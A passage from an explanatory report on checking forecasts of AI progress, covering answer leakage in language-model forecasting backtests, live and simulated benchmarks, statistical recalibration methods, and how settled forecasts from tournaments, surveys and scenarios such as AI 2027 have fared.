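| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best software. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of software changes the forecast by 33 points, over three times the typical error in the backtest.

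Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted the formula mostly to models built before developers began training them to reason at length. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is six points below the 87% forecast for January, within the typical error, and well above the 54% forecast for simple software. Reasoning models had therefore not pushed the leading score above the forecast by that release. But one result on one benchmark can't show whether the formula had the right slope or whether two errors cancelled.

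Later results may not be comparable at all. Costa lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks with a history of events such as corrections, contamination findings and replacements. A backtest runs every model on the same version of a benchmark, but a forecaster can't do this for tests that don't exist yet.

### When the forecaster is a language model

When a company upgrades the language model it uses for forecasting, the old model's track record may not apply to the new one. The company can test the new model on thousands of past questions in an afternoon, but the results could be misleading if the model's training data included some of the answers.

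When milestones are rare, one leaked outcome can ruin a backtest. Suppose a model gives 5% to each of 20 milestones and one of them happens. Its average Brier score is 0.0475. If the model's training data had included that event and the model gave it 100%, the score would fall to 0.0024, a 95% improvement. Milestones that happened are also the most likely to have made news, and so to appear in the training data.

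Paleka and colleagues describe several ways for outcomes to leak, some of which don't depend on the model's memory. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model can deduce that the answer is "no" from the fact that the backtest is being run in 2025, because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. Questions about AI milestones that settle before their deadline give away a "yes" in the same way. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another gave away their answers like this. A model that used such clues to answer 10% of questions perfectly and scored 0.20 on the rest would score 0.18 overall.

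When researchers write questions from news reports after the fact, they overrepresent events that happened. Lists compiled after a surprise have the same bias. On one set of questions written from news reports, even simple classifiers answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly.

Search engines also leak later information into backtests. People edit web pages without changing the stated date, and the engine's ranking reflects later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were mostly about US politics, although the January 6 attack on the Capitol happened in 2021. Even if an analyst removed every page with a wrong date, the model could still infer something about later events from the ranking.

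A model's training data may also include events from after the cutoff its developer publishes. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. The answer may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events from after the model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. They show that leaks could have inflated published results, but acknowledge that they have not shown that any were inflated.

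Telling a model to ignore what it learned after the forecast date does not reliably keep that knowledge out of its forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports substantial leakage with ordinary instructions and with unfiltered search, and argues that models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge predates the forecast. Its proposed system breaks the model's reasoning into claims, checks the date of each, and bases the forecast only on those that pass. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, forecasting start-ups "wipe their bot's memory" by giving it snapshots of past data. These snapshots control what the bot can look up, but they don't change what its underlying model learned in training.

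The closest thing to a weather reforecast is an experiment by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. In autumn 2025 they generated 1,499 questions about the following months, had AI agents research them in October, and stored the findings. They could then give these findings to models released later and tell them a false date. Gemini 3 Pro, released near the end of the year, got a Brier score of 0.134 using GPT-5's research, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5.

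The frozen evidence prevents leaks through search, but giving a model a false date can't remove what it learned in training after October. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro also determined most of the outcomes by searching the web in January 2026. If Gemini 3 Pro misread a question the same way when forecasting and when judging the outcome, it would have an advantage. This advantage is probably small, since a person who checked 100 of the outcomes found four errors, but the gap between the two models is also small.

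### Live questions and simulated worlds

The safest way to prevent leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. For *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected forecasts from four models for all 104 matches. *ForecastBench* asks about future events continuously, taking some questions from prediction markets and generating others from databases, such as records of armed conflicts or share prices. As Epoch AI points out, models can't have seen the answers in training.

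Waiting for questions to settle delays the check. If a developer upgrades its model every three months and questions take six months to settle, the record of settled questions always describes a model at least two versions old.

Live questions also don't prevent models from copying the crowd. In one part of ForecastBench, the organisers give models the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the entrants with that price on 11 August. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price and, after a correction for the 527 forecasters on the list, none did better. Without the correction, about 26 of 527 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level even if every forecaster were as good as the price. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the human crowd, which makes copying pointless.

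Comparing models with human forecasters is also difficult when the human forecasts are old. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model a score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in 2024, so the institute has to rely on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The institute also can't fill in the missing forecasts now because, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes, human forecasts can't be collected retroactively.

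In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a live contest with hundreds of entrants, which is further evidence that AI forecasters are now very good. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says it is still unclear how far this success extends to less conventional questions, which may include those about rare AI milestones. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions in which half came from a single database of armed conflicts and only 4% concerned science and technology.

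Testing forecasts in a simulated world avoids both leaked answers and the wait for outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities. The program then continues the game and scores the answers. Organizers can generate as many new games as they like, including many with rare disasters, and can test every new model on the day it comes out.

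Researchers can also deliberately change conditions in a game, which they can't do with the history of AI. Lee and colleagues copied some games, switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it extra gold, and asked for new forecasts. They also propose replaying each game many times from the same starting point, which would show whether the true chance of an event was closer to 1% or 5%.

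The nine models in the main comparison scored between 0.220 and 0.313 on the yes/no questions, so some did worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between forecasting scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's database questions was 0.43, so skill at forecasting the game is only limited evidence of real-world skill. The 4,655 yes/no questions come from only 11 games, so they contain far fewer than 4,655 independent observations. Lee and colleagues caution that Freeciv has fixed rules and opponents that don't adapt as people do. Even a model that forecast the game perfectly might still be unable to predict when AI will reach a milestone.

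### Correcting forecasts as outcomes arrive

If a rerun or a live record shows that forecasts are consistently too high or too low, an analyst can try to correct the next ones. A common method is logistic rescaling, also called Platt scaling. It converts the probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), applies a straight line, and converts back:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

The intercept *a* moves every forecast up or down, and a slope *b* below 1 makes the forecasts less extreme. In the 100-milestone example, events forecast at 5% happened 10% of the time and events forecast at 40% happened 30% of the time, which gives *a* = −0.63 and *b* = 0.53. The fitted line also turns a forecast of 1% into 4.4%, although the forecaster never stated 1%. This helps when data are scarce, but the 4.4% rests entirely on the assumption that the line continues below 5%.

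Rescaling forecasts can change which forecaster scores better. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest on 177 questions in which a language model scored 0.0999 before rescaling and 0.0934 after it. The human crowd scored 0.0952, and lower is better, so the model beat the crowd only after rescaling.

Other methods keep updating the correction. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, replace each forecast with the frequency of events after the same forecast so far. If a forecaster says 5% for the 31st time, and three of the previous 30 milestones happened, the replacement is 10%. For yes/no events, Foster and Hart prove that the replacements' Brier score is at most

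original score − reliability term + *K*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*,

where *K* is the number of different probabilities the forecaster uses and *t* is the number of forecasts. In the long run the replacements therefore beat the original by at least its whole reliability term, which explains the name "calibeating". The result holds for every sequence of events, with no assumption of stationarity.

The last term in the formula is the penalty for learning from outcomes, and it can be large. In the 100-milestone example, the reliability term is 0.0040, but with two probabilities and 100 forecasts the last term is 0.112. It falls below 0.0040 only after about 4,700 forecasts. That is a worst case. If the milestones were independent and happened at steady rates of 10% and 30%, the replacements' expected score would match the original's after about 400 forecasts. Over the first 100, the replacements would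 do worse, with an expected score of 0.126 against 0.118, because the early ones rest on very few outcomes (after a single non-event, the replacement is 0%).

Foster and Hart's guarantee still holds when the world changes, but the improvement it guarantees may then be very small. The earlier forecaster always says 10%, while 2% of milestones happen before a release and 18% after it. The pooled reliability term is zero, so the result guarantees no improvement. Just after the release, the replacement forecast is 2% when the true chance is 18%, and it reaches 10% only after another 100 milestones. Over those 100, the replacements add about 0.013 to the expected Brier score, twice as much as leaving the forecast at 10%.

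A moving window uses only the most recent outcomes, so old ones stop affecting it sooner, but a short window is noisy. Even if all its outcomes came from after the release, it would need about 23 independent milestones before its frequency was typically closer to 18% than the original 10% was. If each release settled five milestones with a correlation of 0.5, it would take about 14 releases to get the equivalent of 23 independent ones, and the rate would probably have changed again by then.

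### Intervals that adapt

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a method for forecasts of quantities, such as benchmark scores. It builds on conformal inference, which uses past errors to set the width of a prediction interval. For a 90% interval, an analyst finds the size that 90% of past errors did not exceed and extends the interval that far on either side of the new prediction. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, the interval contains the result about 90% of the time, though with only ten past errors the exact figure is 9/11, or 82%.

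To cope with change, Gibbs and Candès adjust the error rate that the interval aims for. Let *α* be the target, *α*ₜ the rate used for forecast *t*, and errₜ equal to 1 if the result falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The update rule is

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where *γ* is the step size. Suppose the target is 10%, the step size is 0.05, and the analyst starts with a 90% interval. After a miss, *α*ₜ falls from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval aims to contain the result 94.5% of the time. After a hit it rises to 0.105, which makes the next interval slightly narrower. Nine hits undo one miss, so the intervals stop drifting when they miss one time in ten.

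Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* outcomes, whatever process produced them, the frequency of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*)/(*Tγ*).

With these numbers, the bound is 0.95/(0.05*T*) = 19/*T*. After 1,000 outcomes it is 0.019, so between 8.1% and 11.9% of the intervals missed. After ten outcomes it is 1.9, which guarantees nothing, because a frequency can't differ from 0.1 by more than 0.9. The bound doesn't exclude any frequency until the 22nd outcome, or until the 202nd with the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès chose for their experiments.

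A larger step gives a tighter bound but can make the intervals useless. With a step size of 0.5, the bound after ten outcomes is 0.28. But a single miss would then push *α*ₜ down to −0.35, and the method would produce infinitely wide intervals for at least the next seven outcomes. These intervals can't miss, so they bring the average miss rate back towards 10% while giving no information about the outcomes.

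The method works well when data are plentiful. Gibbs and Candès applied it to years of daily stock prices, and its coverage stayed close to the target even for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed intervals failed. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the whole series. The intervals could miss after every major AI release and still meet the guarantee by covering enough outcomes between releases.

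The method also can't check small probabilities of rare milestones. If fewer than 10% of milestones happen, someone who always predicts "no" meets a 10% error target, whether the true chance is 0.1% or 5%.

### How many releases are enough?

A correction helps when the error it removes is larger than the error it adds by relying on a small sample. Suppose the forecaster in the 100-milestone example has already corrected their probabilities to 10% and 30%, and a release then multiplies the odds of every milestone by the same factor. The analyst keeps the slope and estimates only the shift in log-odds. The approximate number of outcomes needed before the estimated shift is typically closer to the truth than no shift at all is:

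| Change in the odds | Independent milestones | Releases that settle five correlated milestones each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 150 | 90 |
| 1.5 times | 42 | 25 |
| 2.4 times (the base rate doubles from 14% to 28%) | 7 | 4 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 within each release. A few releases can therefore justify correcting for a very large change, but correcting for a small one would mostly fit noise. Even seven is optimistic, because about one time in ten none of the seven milestones would happen, and the fitted shift would then turn every forecast into 0%. Partial pooling avoids this by moving the forecasts only part of the way toward the fitted values.

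Forecasters can detect an error much sooner from benchmark scores than from yes/no outcomes. Suppose scores scatter around the correct median with standard deviation *s*, and a forecaster's medians are too low by *d*. Raising the next median by the average of the last *n* errors helps on average when *n* is greater than *s*²/*d*². That takes at least two releases if the medians are too low by one standard deviation, five if they are too low by half of one, and 17 if they are too low by a quarter.

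All these counts depend on the error persisting, and two releases can reveal a large error without showing whether it will last. If one release jumped ahead and the next returned to the old trend, a forecaster who had raised every median to match the jump would be too high by the full amount they had added.

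## What the settled AI forecasts show

Forecasters have made checkable predictions about AI since at least 2018, and enough deadlines have passed to examine several track records. Some forecasters gave probabilities or intervals, which an analyst can test for calibration. Others, including *AI 2027* and the State of AI Report (2026), stated only what would happen. The State of AI Report is an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year.

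| Record | Who forecast | What they stated | Settled so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark contest, 2021 | Users of the platform Hypermind | Distributions for four benchmarks | Yearly deadlines, the last in June 2025 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 superforecasters, 89 experts | Probabilities and distributions | 38 of 172 questions |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 421 volunteers | Medians, optional 80% intervals, four probabilities | 10 of 11 questions |
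| AI Digest survey for 2026 | Volunteers | Scores, revenue, public opinion | Nothing until the year ends |
| LEAP, since 2025 | Experts, superforecasters, the public | Probabilities and distributions | Little, as deadlines run to 2040 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The scenario's authors | One value for each date | 15 quantitative predictions |
| State of AI Report, since 2018 | Its authors | Events without probabilities | 69 predictions |

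### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind of the best score on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of math contest problems, but a Google model scored 50.3%.

Hypermind's software may have made some forecasts look worse than they were, because it limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in*, gave a 40% chance that their 90% interval would have included the result for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, if they could have chosen any width. The same participant was 90% sure that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above their 95th percentile.

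A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%, and this time forecasters had expected slightly more. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, far above what Hypermind's forecasters had thought plausible. Both records came from OpenAI's GPT-4, though the MATH record was set by a version with further training on mathematics.

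### The 2022 tournament

The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities they had given to the benchmark scores that models went on to achieve:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
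|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Together with the Mathematical Olympiad question, these average 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. The participants forecast a whole range of scores, and each row uses the score that models actually reached, which nobody knew in 2022. The figures are presumably the probabilities of a score at least that high. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures would spread evenly between 0% and 100%, like PIT values, and would average 50% rather than 100%, even though everything in the table happened.

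The superforecasters' three benchmark figures average 12%, and the experts' average 30%. If the three scores were independent, a calibrated forecaster's figures would add up to the superforecasters' total of 0.366 or less only 0.8% of the time (0.366³/6), and to the experts' total of 0.899 or less about 12% of the time. But the general improvement of language models raised all three scores. If the scores always rose and fell together, the three figures would amount to a single observation, and a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about 12% of the time.

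AI progress clearly exceeded what most superforecasters expected, but how strong the evidence is that their distributions were miscalibrated depends on how closely the benchmarks are related. A fuller test would require the distribution for each of the 38 settled questions and a record of which model settled each AI question.

The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect too little of new technology therefore does not explain the AI results.

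Although the experts did better on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing one group over the other did. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the assumption of no change, but they did not beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.

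### A survey for 2025

AI Digest, which runs yearly forecasting surveys, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Its respondents were not typical of experts or of the public. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, 73% claimed some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results and reported how many of their 80% intervals contained each result. (The counts below follow from its percentages.)

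| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 129 of 149 (87%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 127 of 146 (87%) |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 91 of 130 (70%) |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 109 of 127 (86%) |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 101 of 132 (77%) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 64 of 111 (58%) |
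| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 81 of 111 (73%) |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Four of the five benchmark results were above their median forecasts, but that isn't evidence of a general bias. If the medians were correct, at least four of five independent results would fall on the same side 37.5% of the time.

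Some of the errors concerned companies more than technology. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting a high score on Cybench because it would bring scrutiny, but Anthropic reported one anyway. On revenue, the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

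OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, so the forecasts also show how people reacted to a surprise. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters adjusted slightly too much on this question, although many people suspect that they adjust too slowly. Different people answered before and after the announcement, so the comparison is imperfect.

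### Did the 80% intervals work?

This survey allows a direct check of calibration because about 80% of well-calibrated 80% intervals should contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81.4%) did. If the intervals were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±3 points, and the result would be strong evidence of calibration.

The intervals are far from independent, however, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result. If Cybench's best score had been 65% instead of 82%, many of the 39 intervals that missed would probably have been right. The accuracy of all 684 intervals therefore depends on only five results. Treating the five percentages in the table as five observations gives an average of 81%, with a margin of about ±9 points.

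Counting by release reduces the number again, because at most four releases settled the five questions. Claude Opus 4.5 set the record on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, where according to Planned Obsolescence it solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. Gemini 3 Pro settled RE-Bench. The other two results may have come from the same models or from others. Averaging the two Opus results and counting them once gives 82%, with a margin of ±8 points. A high percentage and a low one happen to cancel, which keeps the margin from growing, but a margin estimated from four numbers isn't very reliable.

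Even four may be too many, because all these models came out of the same year of AI research, and much faster progress that year would have pushed many results above people's intervals at once. The survey gives one observation of how well such people forecast a year, and one observation is not enough to calculate a margin of error. The result is consistent with good calibration, but also with a true long-run coverage of 75% or 88%.

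Adding revenue and public opinion brings the total to 702 of 906, or 77.5%. The average by question is 77% ± 10 points, a range that still includes 80%.

Errors could also cancel here if some respondents always gave intervals that were too narrow and others gave intervals that were too wide. Checking this would require matching each person's intervals across questions, and each person gave at most seven. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been more careful forecasters than the rest.

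### OpenAI's risk levels

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI raised the level in the first three areas. It removed persuasion from its framework in April, so that forecast could not be settled.

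The expected number of increases among the three settled questions was 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.30 = 1.55, and the actual number was three. Under the stated probabilities, the chance of three increases is 11.7% if the questions are independent and 30% if they are as closely linked as those probabilities allow. Neither figure is low enough to reject the forecasts.

The forecasters' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. If the organisers had counted the persuasion question as "no" because OpenAI never raised the persuasion level, the average would have been 0.233, which is better than 0.25. There are so few questions that the treatment of one cancelled category decides whether the forecasters appear to have any skill.

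The weapons forecast was the worst. Epoch AI found that many respondents had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, which is correct as far as Epoch AI knows. These respondents did not expect models to give much help to people with only basic training, which was the other way to reach the "high" level.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

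The 65% depends on how the graders combined their results. Because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, they averaged within each category first, then across categories. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time horizon at 80% success advanced at 1.04 times the expected pace when compared with a typical run of the authors' model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

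Progress also scored badly on "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the initial uplift. The low score therefore reflects that revision more than it reflects progress during the year.

The 65% figure is not a calibration result, whatever the right average is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing. A median does not show how surprised its author would be by slower progress.

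Suppose the forecast had included an 80% interval for the pace of progress, from half to twice the scenario's pace. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a pace at or below 65% of the scenario's would have had a 21% chance, so that result would be no reason to think less of the forecast. If the interval had run from 0.8 to 1.25 times the scenario's pace, the chance would have been 0.7%, and the forecast would have been badly overconfident.

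The grading is still useful for adjusting the scenario. At 65% of the original pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would shift the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both ranges assume that the average over a set of benchmarks, valuations and computing estimates is a good guide to how quickly AI will automate research, which one year's results can't establish.

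### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Several sets of forecasts have deadlines on 31 December 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by then, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. She reviewed them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

| Subject | Task given 80% | In August | Task given 20% | In August |
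|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not reached |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not yet | Make a film of festival quality | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably reached | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not reached |
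| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Reached | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra's probabilities for the ten tasks imply five successes by the end of the year. As of August, there were two clear successes, and at most five if every doubtful case counts. Cotra judges that milestones have been arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but her probabilities can't be scored yet because most "no" answers can't be settled before the deadline. If her probabilities were right and the tasks were independent, there would be only a 2% chance of eight or more successes, so a total that high would be evidence that she had been too cautious.

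The dispute over the mathematics paper could matter as much as any technical advance. AI systems had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Cotra thought this met the spirit of her prediction, but several people told her that the systems could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. Her Brier penalty on that question will be 0.64 if she counts the milestone as reached and 0.04 if she doesn't, which changes her average over ten questions by 0.06. The expected average is 0.16. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

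Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. On METR's November 2026 suite, recent models had a time horizon of about 40 hours, near her 80th percentile. If that figure holds through the end of the year, her median will have been about 40% too low, but she will have given the result a reasonable chance.

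On the same measure, *AI 2027* appears to have predicted faster progress than occurred. In a typical run of its forecasting model at the scenario's speed, the horizon at 80% success reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. An AI model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because it needs easier tasks to succeed more often, so if the longest 50% horizon was about one week in November, the 80% horizon must have been shorter than that. The change of suite makes the exact gap uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of more than three.

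LEAP's forecasts have already proved too low on at least one benchmark. The panel's median forecast for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, was 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The best score can't fall, so the final result will be more than twice the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* stresses how much the panelists disagreed. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

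To test the panel's calibration on this question, an analyst would need the probability it gave to 33% or more. The appendices to Murphy and colleagues' paper include question-by-question results and a method for combining individual distributions, so LEAP could eventually support a much better check than the medians do.

Some LEAP answers can't be tested as probabilities. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The 23% is a predicted share of the panel, and it doesn't show how sure the experts were of that prediction. It should be scored by its distance from the actual share.

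The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. It asks about benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One of the project's staff came 10th of 413 in the 2025 survey, but eleven questions from a single year can't show whether he would do so again. If enough of the same people took part in both years, their results would help distinguish skill from luck.

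### Hits and misses without probabilities

The State of AI Report has the longest record. It grades its own predictions and lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

Neither percentage measures reliability, because the authors didn't state how sure they were of each prediction. If they had thought each one was 50% likely, a 48% hit rate would be almost perfect calibration, with a reliability term of 0.0005. If they had been 90% sure each time, the reliability term would be 0.18, which is very poor. Nobody can calculate resolution either, because no record distinguishes the predictions they thought nearly certain from those they thought unlikely.

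The authors acknowledge that they could raise their hit rate by choosing safer predictions, but say they prefer ones that are informative when wrong.

The grading adds more uncertainty. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for every verdict. It predicted that opposition to data centres would affect certain elections in 2026 and gave itself a partial hit before the November results were known. In the latest round, half of the ten verdicts were partial. Counting all 13 partial hits in the full record as misses would make the overall hit rate 48%, and counting them all as hits would make it 67%.

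Many of the misses were errors of timing, since the events did happen, but later than predicted. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They graded this as a miss, although they report that spending later passed that level. An analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which gave half credit for partial hits, scored them at 75% on what the industry would do, but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics. The last two categories contain four predictions each, so the difference could easily be luck.

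### Who was asked

The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated benchmark scores, while the median respondent in the survey for 2025 was close. These were different groups of people, so the comparison doesn't show whether forecasters have improved. The survey attracted readers who already expected very fast progress, and LEAP's broader panel, which began forecasting in 2025, was still much too low on LiveCodeBench Pro. Measuring improvement would require following the same people over several years, as LEAP intends to do.

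Expecting fast progress did not always make forecasts more accurate. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey despite overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also expected AI revenue of only $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

Forecasting errors have differed by subject for years. An earlier analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Raising every AI forecast by the same amount would have improved the benchmark forecasts and made the others worse.

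Public predictions provide more examples of developments expected too soon, many of them collected in *2025 in AI predictions*. One was that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it lists is 37.2%, by Gemini 3 Pro. The list includes only selected predictions, so it can't show how often public predictions fail.
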